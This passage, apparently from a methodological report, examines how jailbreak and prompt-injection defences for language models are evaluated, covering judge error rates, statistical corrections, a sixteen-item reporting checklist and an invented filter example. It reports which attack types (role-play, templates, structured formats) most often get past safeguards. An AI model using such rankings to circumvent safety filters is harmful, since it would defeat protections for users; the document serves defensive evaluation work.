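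Researchers can also bias an evaluation by choosing the comparison system after seeing the results. A safety router is a defence that sends each request to whichever of several models it expects to answer most safely, and researchers usually compare it with the best single model. If they use the test results to decide which model is best, they give the comparison an advantage that no company would have in practice. Bhatti and Vaddina tested routers that chose between two models, using topics absent from the training data. The router gave harmful answers to 22.3% of requests on average, slightly less than the 23.0% for the model that looked safer in training but clearly more than the 18.7% for the model that turned out safer in the test. When the training and test requests covered the same topics, choosing the single model with hindsight gave an advantage of only 0.3 percentage points.

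Developers often build the comparison system by removing one part of a defence, to see what that part contributes. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) checked the logs of their own system, CASCADE, which screens text for agents that use outside tools. They had previously presented three versions as the same system with successive parts added. They found that the rule-based part they had tested alone was a different program from the one in the full system, so the difference between the two results did not measure what the other parts added. They also found that a component meant to check the agent's output had been checking a copy of the input. In the version without the optional language-model review, this component caused all 23 denials of benign requests.

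### Turning outcomes into successes and failures

Some defences have more than two possible outcomes. CASCADE, for example, can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. In the version without the language-model review, the false-positive rate is 11.70% if a referral of a benign request counts as an error and 1.51% if only a block does. That version referred 68.5% of all requests. A company with no staff to review referrals would have to treat each one as a block or an approval, and it couldn't judge from either rate alone how the system would work in practice.

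The two-way classification can also hide a component's entire effect. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş added the language-model review, which examined about a third of requests, took 2.5 seconds for each, and changed 1,492 referrals into blocks. Because the evaluation counted referrals as detections, every published accuracy figure stayed the same.

### Judges that disagree

Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges, one from HarmBench and one from StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 responses collected by running ten attacks on 25 models with 300 harmful requests. The StrongREJECT judge has a stricter definition of success and therefore produced lower attack success rates. The difference between the judges reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, and it varied even among four models built from the same original model. Because the difference varied, switching judges could change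 which attack looks strongest or which model looks safest.

Bhatti and Vaddina found such a change in published results for 44 models. Two judges agreed on 82.8% of the verdicts but picked different models as the safest. On over-refusal, their top-five lists had only one model in common.

A judge's errors can also make a small difference look conclusive. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a 2024 comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimating some counts from a published chart. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers commonly treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

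| Measure | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled correctly, automatic judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| The same requests, human verdicts | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Benign requests answered | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |

The automatic judge underestimated Claude by 11.1 percentage points and o1 by 4.5, and most of o1's apparent lead came from this difference. Testing more requests would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. According to Beyer and colleagues, larger private datasets still supported the original paper's main finding.

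The same problem can affect tests of defences, because a defence may change how a model writes. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges wrongly flag models more often when they are protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. An unchecked judge would make this defence look weaker than it is. If a judge instead missed harmful content in a defended model's polite, roundabout answers, the defence would look stronger than it is.

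Rare judge errors add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and its errors are independent, an attack that never works still has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success in 100 attempts.

### Checking a judge by hand

Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check about 100 of a judge's verdicts whenever researchers introduce a new attack or defence. A random sample of that size can contain too few flagged answers to show how often the flags are right. For example, if a judge flags 50 of 1,000 answers, a random sample of 100 would contain only about five flagged answers.

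The testers could instead check all 50 flagged answers and a random 100 of the 950 others. If 40 of the flagged answers and 2 of the 100 others are harmful, they can estimate that 2% of the 950 unflagged answers, or about 19, are harmful. Adding the 40 confirmed ones gives about 59 harmful answers out of 1,000, or 5.9%, compared with the 5.0% the judge flagged.

The estimate is still rough, because two harmful answers in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate between 0.2% and 7.0%, or between 2 and 67 missed answers among the 950. Checking more of the unflagged answers would therefore improve the estimate most. Checking only the flagged answers would not show how many harmful answers the judge missed. Testers also need to check the defended and undefended systems separately, since the judge's error rates may differ between them.

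### The MLCommons benchmark and its judge

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is a rare case in which testers published their judge's error rates along with the results. Maple and colleagues ranked downloadable chat models by their downloads in the previous month and selected ten, taking at most one per developer in each of two size classes. Two became unavailable on the hosting service before testing, which left three smaller models and five larger ones.

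Because the testing was paired, with every request sent in both plain and attacked form at the same settings, differences in topic can't explain the rise in unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The averages hide large differences between systems and attacks:

- **Systems.** The three with fewer unsafe answers under attack were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B got worse by 3.3 percentage points.
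- **Topics.** On plain requests, the unsafe rate ranged from 1.56% for violent crime to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, the range narrowed to between 14.78% and 22.66%. Sexual content was the only topic on which the attacks seemed to lower the rate, by 2.64 points.
- **Attacks.** Role-play and templates led to unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoded requests, direct attempts to override instructions and two kinds of altered wording had rates of 12.0% to 14.9%.

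An earlier version of the benchmark found an average gap of 19.8 points between plain and attacked requests, compared with 7.57 in the later version. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller gap doesn't show that models have become safer, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

They also disclose that one attack used the model Qwen2.5-7B to write its prompts, and that a version of the same model was among the eight systems tested. The team had used that version to choose the most effective settings for the attacks. The version's result may therefore look worse than it should, although they calculate that removing the Qwen2.5-7B attack would not change its grade.

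To measure the judge's errors, the team collected 859 answers from 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 systems. Nine people labelled the first 40, and one person labelled the rest. The judge missed 16.4% of the answers labelled unsafe and wrongly flagged 37.9% of those labelled safe. The team chose this judge because it missed few unsafe answers, even though it raised more false alarms. They caution against treating the rates of unsafe answers as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to compare systems.

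### A correction that gives an impossible result

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can estimate the true rate of unsafe answers. Let $\pi$ be the true rate, $m$ the share of unsafe answers that the judge misses and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The share of all answers that the judge flags is then

$$q = \pi(1 - m) + (1 - \pi)f$$

and solving for the true rate gives

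$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{1 - m - f}$$

Epidemiologists use this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. Maple and colleagues do not apply it, and the following calculation is not theirs. With their published error rates, the estimate for attacked requests is

$$\pi = \frac{0.1865 - 0.379}{1 - 0.164 - 0.379} \approx -0.42$$

For plain requests, it is about −0.59, but a share of answers cannot be negative. A judge that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe answers and correctly flags 83.6% of unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers. This judge flagged only 18.65% of the answers to attacked requests. The contrast is greatest for plain requests about violent crime, where the judge should have flagged about 73 of the 192 answers even if all of them had been safe, but flagged only 3.

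The two measured error rates therefore can't both hold for the benchmark's own answers. The most likely reason is that the 859 labelled answers were harder to judge because they came from attacks. Plain requests produce many clear refusals, which the judge's first stage looks for and which always count as safe. Another possible reason is that the person who labelled most of the answers may have marked some unsafe ones as safe, in which case some of the judge's supposed false alarms were correct.

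Chance is a less likely explanation. Even if only 100 of the 859 answers were safe, the 95% interval around 37.9% would run from about 28% to 48%. But the true uncertainty may be larger, because all the answers came from just 15 requests.

The next table shows why the missing error rates matter. It keeps the share of unsafe answers missed at 16.4% and varies the false-alarm rate, using illustrative values, not measurements.

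| Safe answers wrongly flagged | True unsafe rate, plain | True unsafe rate, attacked | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in both conditions | 7.7% | 17.4% | 9.6 points |
| 10% in both conditions | 1.5% | 11.8% | 10.3 points |
| 5% plain, 12% attacked | 7.7% | 9.3% | 1.6 points |
| 5% plain, 15% attacked | 7.7% | 5.3% | −2.4 points |

If the judge makes the same errors in both conditions, the attacks did more damage than the published 7.57 points. If it raises more false alarms on answers to attacks, much or all of the gap could come from the judge. Maple and colleagues say that answers to jailbreaks are harder to assess. Paired testing can't solve this, because it keeps the requests the same but not the kind of answer the judge reads.

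Grading on a relative scale does not remove the error either. The benchmark divides each system's unsafe rate by that of a reference system. A ratio of 3 or more is graded "Poor", and a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is graded "Good". If the reference system has a true unsafe rate of 2% and another system has a rate of 8%, the ratio is 4 and the second system deserves "Poor". But with a judge that misses 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the measured rates would be 11.5% and 15.9%, a ratio of 1.4, and the second system would be graded "Good".

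The judge's errors may also have influenced which requests entered the benchmark, because a request qualified only if the judge marked answers from at least two of 12 systems as unsafe. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers at random, a request that all 12 systems answered safely would still qualify about 12% of the time. Human reviewers then chose the final requests, but they were looking for clear harmful aims and wording suited to the attacks.

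These problems are visible only because Maple and colleagues published their error rates. If testers write only that "an AI judge scored the answers", their report may have the same problems, and readers would have no way to find them. To use the correction properly, testers need to measure error rates on a random sample of the benchmark's own answers, separately for each condition, and include the uncertainty of those rates in the final result.

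### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, a test gives only an estimate of how a defence would do on similar requests. In the example from Beyer and colleagues, with 75 successes in 150 attacks, the 95% confidence interval is 41.7% to 58.3%. Testers who repeated the experiment many times with new requests, and calculated an interval each time, would capture the true rate in at least 95% of the intervals. For rates that aren't close to 0% or 100%, a simple approximation is

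$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1 - \hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate and $n$ the number of independent tests. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tests.

The approximation fails when there are no successes, because it gives an interval of zero width. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent tests is $(1 - p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

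$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no attack succeeds in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.3% if none succeeds in 1,000, using a one-sided 95% bound. A two-sided 95% interval for 100 attempts has an upper limit of 3.6%, so evaluators have to state which kind they report.

The filter in the first example prevented failures on 2 of 100 requests, with an interval of 0.2% to 7.0%. The bare model failed on ten of those requests, so the filter prevented 20% of the model's failures, with an interval of 2.5% to 56%. The test shows that the filter helps on some requests, but it is too small to show whether the filter would stop a few of the model's failures or more than half. Testers who want a narrower interval need more requests that the bare model fails to refuse, since the other 90 add almost no information about this share.

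When two systems are tested on the same requests, the strength of the evidence for a difference depends on how many outcomes changed in each direction, as well as on the two rates. Suppose a defence lowers the number of successful attacks from 40 to 30 in 200 requests. If it stopped ten attacks and allowed no new ones, the p-value is about 0.002, which is strong evidence of an improvement. If it stopped 35 attacks but allowed 25 that had previously failed, the p-value is about 0.25, and the change could easily be chance. Both results would be summarised as a fall from 20% to 15%, so readers can tell them apart only if the report gives the number of requests that changed in each direction.

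### Many attempts on the same requests

The formulas above assume that each test is independent. Ten attacks on one request are not, because a system that gives in to one may give in to others for the same reason, such as not recognising that the topic is dangerous. If testers make $a$ attempts on each request and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same request, the effective sample size is roughly

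$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (a - 1)\rho}$$

With ten attempts on each of 100 requests and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts on the same request, the 1,000 attempts give about as much information as 182 independent ones. If 50 attempts succeed, the confidence interval for the success rate is about 3.8% to 6.5% when the correlation is ignored, and about 2.7% to 9.2% when the effective sample size of 182 is used.

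Correlation between attempts on the same request is a bigger problem when no attack succeeds, because testers can't estimate it from results that are all the same. A cautious report would then use the number of requests as the sample size. If 1,000 attempts on 100 requests all fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3%, rather than the 0.3% given by counting every attempt. More attempts per request give better information about those 100 requests, so the right calculation depends on whether the developer's claim concerns them or harmful requests in general.

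Each of the four defences that Bhatti and Vaddina examined had no successful attacks in 130 runs. If those runs had been independent, the two-sided interval for the attack success rate would have an upper limit of 2.8%. But the runs repeated a few scenarios, which were the same for all four defences. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore count the four results as one repeated test, so the results do not amount to 520 independent runs without a successful attack.

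Datasets can contain hidden repetition too. Almost two-thirds of the 5,000 records used to test CASCADE were texts placed inside one of five fixed templates. These copies made the sample look larger. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş traced nearly all of them to their originals and found that the templates also made the test easier. For the same texts, adding a template raised the detection rate from 86.0% to 98.0% and lowered the false-positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2%.

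In the MLCommons benchmark, each topic has only 24 requests, however many attacks and systems the team combines them with. The plain unsafe rate for sexual content is 39 of 192 answers. Even if all 192 were independent, the interval would be about 15% to 27%, so the apparent 2.64-point improvement under attack could easily be chance. Maple and colleagues have withheld results for each system on each topic until they can give reliable margins of error, and they plan to add more requests.

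Testers can use a bootstrap to avoid estimating the correlation between attempts on the same request. They draw requests at random from the test set, with replacement, keep all the attempts for each one, and recalculate the attack success rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval that accounts for related attempts. If several requests are variants of the same original, testers draw the whole group together. The method can't reveal kinds of defence failure that never occurred in the test, so it doesn't help when every attack failed.

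### What to report about the comparison, judge and uncertainty

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Comparison system | Exact versions and settings of the system with and without the defence, and every difference between them |
| Matching | Whether both systems faced the same requests, attacks, budgets and types of run, and how many runs remain after matching |
| Overlap | Number of requests stopped by the model alone, the defence alone, both or neither, for harmful and benign requests |
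| Defence's input | What the defence could read, and whether it received anything that a deployed version would not |
| Choice of comparison | When and how the testers chose the comparison system, and whether they had seen the test results |
| Outcomes | Number of requests allowed, blocked and referred to a person, before any conversion into successes and failures |
| Judge | Model, version, instructions and scoring rule, how much of each answer it read, and whether it also served as an attacker or a system under test |
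| Judge errors | Unsafe answers missed and safe answers flagged, separately for the defended and undefended systems, with the number of answers checked |
| Human labels | How the testers chose the answers to check, how many people labelled each one, and how often they agreed |
| Second judge | Results under at least one other judge, and any change in the ranking |
| Correction | Rates before and after correcting for judge error, or the reason for not correcting them |
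| Uncertainty | Confidence interval for each main result and for the difference between systems, with the method and whether it is one-sided or two-sided |
| Changes by request | Number of requests on which the defence stopped an attack, and number on which it allowed a new one |
| Independent units | Number of distinct requests as well as attempts, and how the interval allows for repeated or related ones |

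## A minimum checklist and a worked report

The reporting fields for requests, attacks, policies, help-seeking, interaction length and comparisons total 67, which is more than most testers will fill in. The checklist below condenses them into 16 items. It has no passing score, unlike the FAR.AI Minimal Standard that Timm and colleagues propose.

The evidence testers need depends on what they claim. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to AI tools that write software. A few hand-picked examples support only the claim that something is feasible. A controlled benchmark supports comparisons under its own conditions, and claims about everyday use need evidence from everyday use. The last column of the checklist follows the same principle.

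| Group | Item | What to state | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | Claim | Exact wording, product version, test date, who ran and paid for the test, and what result would have disproved the claim | Any claim |
| | Attacker | Assumed goals, knowledge, access and resources | Any claim |
| Data | Requests | Source, number of distinct requests of each type, and how the testers chose them | Any claim |
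| | Coverage | Results by topic, wording and language | Claims about more than one topic or language |
| | Separation | How the testers kept test requests out of the training data | Claims about new requests |
| Attacks | Mechanisms | Types of attack, their source, and the result for each type | Any claim |
| | Budget | What counts as an attempt, how many the attacker had, and success per attempt and per request | Any claim |
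| | Adapted attacks | Results of attacks designed for this defence, and the effort behind them | Claims about determined attackers, including words such as "robust" or "secure" |
| Policy target | Policy | Full text and version, and the rule for counting a failure | Any claim |
| | Side effects | Results for benign and dual-use requests | Any claim |
| | Help-seeking | Harmful detail and bare refusals, counted separately | Claims about products open to the public |
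| Horizon | Length | Number of turns, and whether one unsafe answer makes a conversation a failure | Any claim |
| | Longer use | Failures by number of turns, and results across sessions, accounts or agent actions | Claims about any of these |
| Comparison system | Comparison | Matched results without the defence, and how many failures the defence itself prevented | Claims that the defence improved something |
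| Judging and uncertainty | Judge | Who or what judged the answers, and its error rates with and without the defence | Any claim |
| | Uncertainty | Confidence intervals based on the number of distinct requests | Any claim |

Testers fill in all sixteen items. Six apply only to certain kinds of claim, and testers who don't make that kind of claim can write "not tested". The other ten mostly describe the test, so testers already have the information, though part of an entry can still be "not tested". If an item is blank, readers can't tell whether the testers skipped a test or left out a bad result.

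*The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) proposes a longer, 13-category record for AI products and accepts "not assessed" and "withheld" as entries. It warns that such a record could become "compliance theater" if organisations reward people for completing it instead of for sound reasoning.

### A worked report

SampleGuard, its developer and all the numbers below are invented. SampleGuard is a filter for a public chatbot. It reads each user message separately and replaces the chatbot's answer with a fixed refusal if the message looks dangerous. The developer wants to announce that "SampleGuard cuts attack success from 60% to 4%".

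| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | As above, for version 2.1 in November 2026. The developer ran and paid for the test, and decided beforehand that a reduction of less than half would disprove the claim |
| Attacker | A member of the public who uses published attacks and sees only the chatbot's answers |
| Requests | 200 harmful, 200 benign, 100 dual-use and 100 help-seeking, after removing near-duplicates. Half are hand-written and half are a random sample from public sets |
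| Coverage | Harmful requests broken with the filter on: fraud 21 of 50, hacking 13 of 50, drugs 7 of 50, weapons 3 of 50. Blunt wording 10 of 100, indirect wording 34 of 100. Languages other than English: not tested |
| Separation | The filter's training data came from other sources. The chatbot's training data: unknown |
| Mechanisms | Ten published attacks, two from each of five types. Success per attempt with the filter ranged from 1.5% (overriding instructions) to 8.5% (role-play). Images: not tested |
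| Budget | One attempt with each attack, so ten per request, plus one twenty-turn conversation per request |
| Adapted attacks | Not tested |
| Policy | The developer's published policy, version 3. Harmful help means usable detail that materially helps someone do harm |
| Side effects | In the results table |
| Help-seeking | In the results table, using a rubric that two clinicians helped to write |
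| Length | One turn and twenty turns. Any harmful answer makes the whole conversation a failure |
| Longer use | With the filter, 6 of 200 conversations had failed by turn 1, 25 by turn 5, 45 by turn 10 and 62 by turn 20. Sessions with memory, linked accounts and agents: not tested |
| Comparison | Same chatbot, requests, attacks and settings without the filter. The filter blocked 1,620 of 2,000 single-turn attempts, of which 1,120 would have produced harmful help |
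| Judge | A language model. People read all 380 single-turn answers that passed the filter and 300 of those it blocked. Their corrections change 60% to 57% and 4% to 4.4%. They also checked 200 verdicts on long conversations and agreed with 188 |
| Uncertainty | With the filter, the 95% intervals are 2.6% to 5.4% per attempt, 16% to 28% per request within ten attempts, and 25% to 37% for conversations |

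The next table gives the main results. The testers used attacks only with the harmful requests. In the twenty-turn columns, each figure is the share of conversations with at least one answer of the type listed in that row, so a conversation can count in two rows.

| Requests and outcome | One turn, no filter | One turn, filter | Twenty turns, no filter | Twenty turns, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
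| Harmful: harmful help, per attempt | 60% | 4% | – | – |
| Harmful: harmful help, per request | 95% | 22% | 90% | 31% |
| Benign: refused or needlessly restricted | 2% | 6% | 5% | 23% |
| Dual-use: detail beyond the stated limit | 18% | 7% | 35% | 19% |
| Dual-use: refused despite a useful safe answer | 9% | 31% | 14% | 45% |
| Help-seeking: harmful detail | 3% | 1% | 9% | 6% |
| Help-seeking: bare refusal | 11% | 34% | 16% | 41% |

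The developer's "60% to 4%" is correct, but it covers only the first row. In the single-turn test, the filter reduced correct answers to dual-use requests from 73 to 62 out of 100. For people seeking help, it stopped two harmful answers, but supportive answers fell from 86 to 65. The developer could easily repair part of this damage by adding support and crisis contacts to the fixed refusal.

Percentages also don't show how many people a defence affects. Yu and colleagues suggest combining test results with estimates of how often each situation occurs, and show that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in estimated risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a chatbot with a million weekly users would have 1,500 such users a week. If their messages resembled the help-seeking requests in the test, the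 filter would raise the number who get a bare refusal from about 165 to 510.

### The headline, rewritten

Palia and colleagues recommend that evaluators state the narrowest claim their evidence supports, along with what it does not establish. For SampleGuard, that could read:

> In English, SampleGuard 2.1 reduced the success rate of ten published single-message attacks from 60% to 4%. Attackers who tried all ten still got harmful help with 22% of requests, and those who kept a conversation going for twenty turns got it with 31%. The filter also increased bare refusals to people seeking help from 11% to 34%, and unnecessary refusals of dual-use requests from 9% to 31%. We have not tested other languages, agents or attacks designed for SampleGuard.

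The developer can write "reduced" because it ran a matched comparison. It can't call SampleGuard "robust", because nobody has tried to design an attack against it. It also can't say that long conversations weaken the filter, because the attacker had twenty messages in a conversation but only ten separate attempts.

A marketing department will probably want a one-sentence summary. This one is less exact than the full report but still accurate: "In our English tests, SampleGuard stopped most published attacks, but persistent attackers still succeeded on 22% to 31% of requests, and more people seeking help were turned away."

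Customers can reasonably make different decisions based on the same entries. A bank that wants to discourage casual misuse of a staff chatbot might accept the filter, while a youth charity should reject this version. The bank should also want to know that the developer tested its own product, which is a potential conflict of interest. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), includes such conflicts in its minimum list of disclosures.

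### How existing checklists compare

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known reporting checklist for dangerous capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts. The checklist covers benchmarks that measure what a model knows or can do in chemistry and biology. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and scoring, how testers drew out the model's abilities, results, comparison with people, and interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

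Outsiders can also use STREAM to assess a published report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares STREAM with three reports that AI developers published before it existed.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is closer to the subject because it concerns defences against misuse. It recommends that a developer state what misuse its safeguards must prevent and by whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

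The table shows which of the four basic items each set of guidance covers.

| Guidance | Data diversity | Attack diversity | Policy target | Interaction horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Partly: number and type of test items, with an example | No: only the safeguards in use and the methods for drawing out abilities | Partly: how the testers created the grading criteria | No |
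| Beyer and colleagues | Yes: size, selection, language and separate training data | Partly: budgets and software settings | Yes: content that most developers prohibit | Partly: a call for multi-turn data |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes: risks covered and left out | Partly: open-ended searches for new failures | Partly: clear definitions and justified severity scales | Partly: an example of a gap to disclose |
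| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Yes: variety, number and possible leakage | Out of scope | Partly: definition of what the test measures, and scoring rubrics | Agents are out of scope |
| AI Security Institute | Not among the five steps | Yes: red teaming, fixed tests and automated attacks | Yes: requirements based on the developer's own policies | Not among the five steps |

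None of the five covers all four items fully, mostly because they serve other purposes. STREAM is for capability tests, where a correct answer is usually the same for everyone and the tester is not trying to get past a defence. Beyer and colleagues wanted research papers to be comparable, so they focused on datasets, software and judges.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its guidance on NIST's January draft about automated benchmarks. NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation too. Its latest draft, on how much AI helps people carry out tasks, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

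The existing lists also contain useful items that the sixteen leave out. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report how long they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant. The AI Security Institute's list includes a plan for reassessment, which matters because new attacks can make an old result obsolete. A developer who relies on a test for more than a few months should also report the date of the next test.

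*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found similar gaps in a neighbouring field when it examined a benchmark for programs that defend simulated computer networks. It checked five published comparison tables for four details: the exact program, how the testers handled randomness, the definition of success and the attacker. No table gave all four. Two runs of the same program could differ by up to 14.9 points, more than three times the gap between the top two entries on the leaderboard.

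### Publishing results without publishing attacks

One objection to detailed reporting is that it helps attackers. ISED warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would amount to a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". Another objection is that developers can train a defence on the published requests.

Most entries in the checklist pose little of either risk, because they contain only counts, categories and rates. For example, SampleGuard's report says that role-play worked best but doesn't include what the attackers wrote. The riskiest entries are the results by topic and by type of attack, which show where the defence is weakest.

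Maple and colleagues faced the same choice with the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. They published the methods and withheld the material that would help someone repeat the attacks.

| Part of the benchmark | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Categories, and results for each category averaged over all systems | The specific attacks, rewritten prompts, code and settings |
| Judge | Stages, scoring rubric, rules for violations and measured error rates | The models used, their instructions, decision thresholds and the method of combining verdicts |
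| Results | Overall grade and resilience gap for each system, and results for each kind of harm averaged over all systems | Results for each system on each kind of harm or attack |

MLCommons keeps the complete evidence, including the prompts, answers and human labels, for authorised auditors and researchers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for individual developers, who would give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in their reports.

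Because nobody can take back a published result, Maple and colleagues judged each disclosure by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They considered how severe and reversible that harm would be, whether the content has any lawful use, and whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials. For weapons that could cause mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across systems.

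Maple and colleagues reached a different conclusion about child sexual exploitation. The content has no lawful purpose, but child-safety experts told them that results for each system would help organisations that respond to this abuse. They therefore expect to publish these results once the margins of error are reliable. Some of the detail is thus missing because of the quality of the measurements rather than the danger of publishing them.

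Keeping prompts private also makes it harder to train for the test. MLCommons' general safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, split into a public practice set and a private official set. But other researchers can't rerun a test with private prompts, so JailbreakBench requires the open release of attacks.

Testers can get some of both benefits by using a public set and a private set and reporting the results separately. If attacks succeed 4% of the time on the public requests and 15% on the private ones, the developer may have trained on the public set, or the private requests may be harder. The second explanation is less likely if the undefended system does equally well on both sets. ISED adds that a small private set is not enough, because developers can use the public part to generate similar training examples.

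SampleGuard's developer could publish every entry except the results for individual topics and types of attack, and mark those as "withheld". Palia and colleagues want developers to give a reason for withholding an entry and explain how doing so limits outside scrutiny. Here, readers would not learn that the filter fails on 42% of fraud requests, which a bank would particularly want to know. The developer could give the bank that figure privately.

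### What outsiders still cannot check

Published error rates let outsiders find some mistakes. They were enough to show that the MLCommons judge can't have had the same error rates on the benchmark as on the 859 answers used to check it. But finding the cause would require reading the answers, which only authorised reviewers can do.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the testers carried out the attacks competently. "Two role-play attacks" is a valid entry whether the attacks were strong or failed because of a formatting error. Outsiders can't confirm that a developer kept the test requests out of its training data, or that customers get the version it tested.

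An authorised reviewer can check much of this, so readers need to know who the reviewer is and what they examined. Maple and colleagues argue that verification should not depend on developers' assurances. The only review they report so far is of the attack software, by an MLCommons member organisation. That is better than no review, but it is not a check of the results by someone unconnected to the benchmark.

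Selective reporting is harder to detect, even for a reviewer. A developer could run ten evaluations, keep only the records of the best one and fill in all sixteen items truthfully. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report whether they registered in advance what would disprove their conclusions, and Maple and colleagues suggest timestamped submissions. If SampleGuard's developer had given a reviewer its test plan before starting, the reviewer could check that the published test matched the plan. The reviewer still wouldn't know about any trial runs the developer had done before writing the plan.

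## What checklists have achieved in research publishing

The sixteen-item checklist has no track record, but journals and conferences have used similar ones for years. Medical researchers have measured whether such checklists improve papers, once in a randomised trial. The evidence from machine learning is newer and mostly concerns how carefully authors fill them in.

### Clinical trials

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for reports of trials that assign patients to treatments at random. More than 600 medical journals have endorsed it since 1996. According to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, a journal typically endorses the checklist by supporting, recommending or requiring it in the instructions to authors.

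Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. They compared journals that endorse CONSORT with other journals on 27 measures of complete reporting. The endorsing journals did better on 25 of them, and five of the differences were statistically significant. One of the five was an overall score, and the table shows the other four. A ratio of 1.81 means that the share of trials reporting the item was 81% higher in endorsing journals, for example 36% instead of 20%.

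| What the trial report explained | Ratio | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers hid the next patient's treatment from the people enrolling patients | 1.81 | 1.25–2.61 |
| How they chose the number of patients | 1.61 | 1.13–2.29 |
| How they produced the random order | 1.59 | 1.38–1.84 |
| The scientific reason for the trial | 1.07 | 1.01–1.14 |

Better reporting of the first three items is useful because it helps readers judge whether a trial's result could be biased or due to chance. The fourth difference is small, and it was no longer statistically significant when Turner and colleagues excluded evaluations that used a looser definition of endorsement.

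None of the 50 evaluations assigned journals or papers at random. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors, in which case the checklist explains only part of any improvement in reporting. Turner and colleagues could not find out which journals enforced the checklist. Three of the review's five authors lead the group that maintains CONSORT.

### A randomised trial with animal studies

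Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, avoided the problem of stricter editors by running their experiment inside one journal, PLOS ONE. They tested ARRIVE, a checklist for reporting research on live animals, which they divided into 38 items.

The trial randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts to two groups in 2015. For 845 manuscripts, the journal asked authors to complete the checklist and give the page on which each item appeared. It handled the other 844 as usual. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. The journal accepted 672 manuscripts, and two trained assessors scored each accepted manuscript without knowing its group.

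| Measure | No request | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts that reported all 38 items | 0% | 0% |
| Median share of relevant items reported | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Reported the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Reported whether they assigned animals to groups at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Explained the number of animals | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Reported whether the people measuring results knew each animal's group | 18.8% | 19.2% |
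| Median days in the editorial office | 6 | 9 |

Of the 38 items, only the one on living conditions showed a statistically significant improvement. The trial was large enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single item, but it could have missed smaller improvements. Hair and colleagues analysed the figures for random assignment separately and did not test them for significance.

The effect was most likely weak because nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. If authors ignored two requests, their manuscript still went forward. The request also came after the experiments had finished, when authors could easily add a sentence about food and lighting but couldn't go back and calculate how many animals they needed. Similarly, testers of AI defences can add the attempt budget to a finished report, but they can't add an adapted attack without running it.

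The length of the checklist may also have mattered. The assessors answered 108 questions to score the 38 items, and on one question they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Hair and colleagues suggest using fewer items and concentrating on the most important ones.

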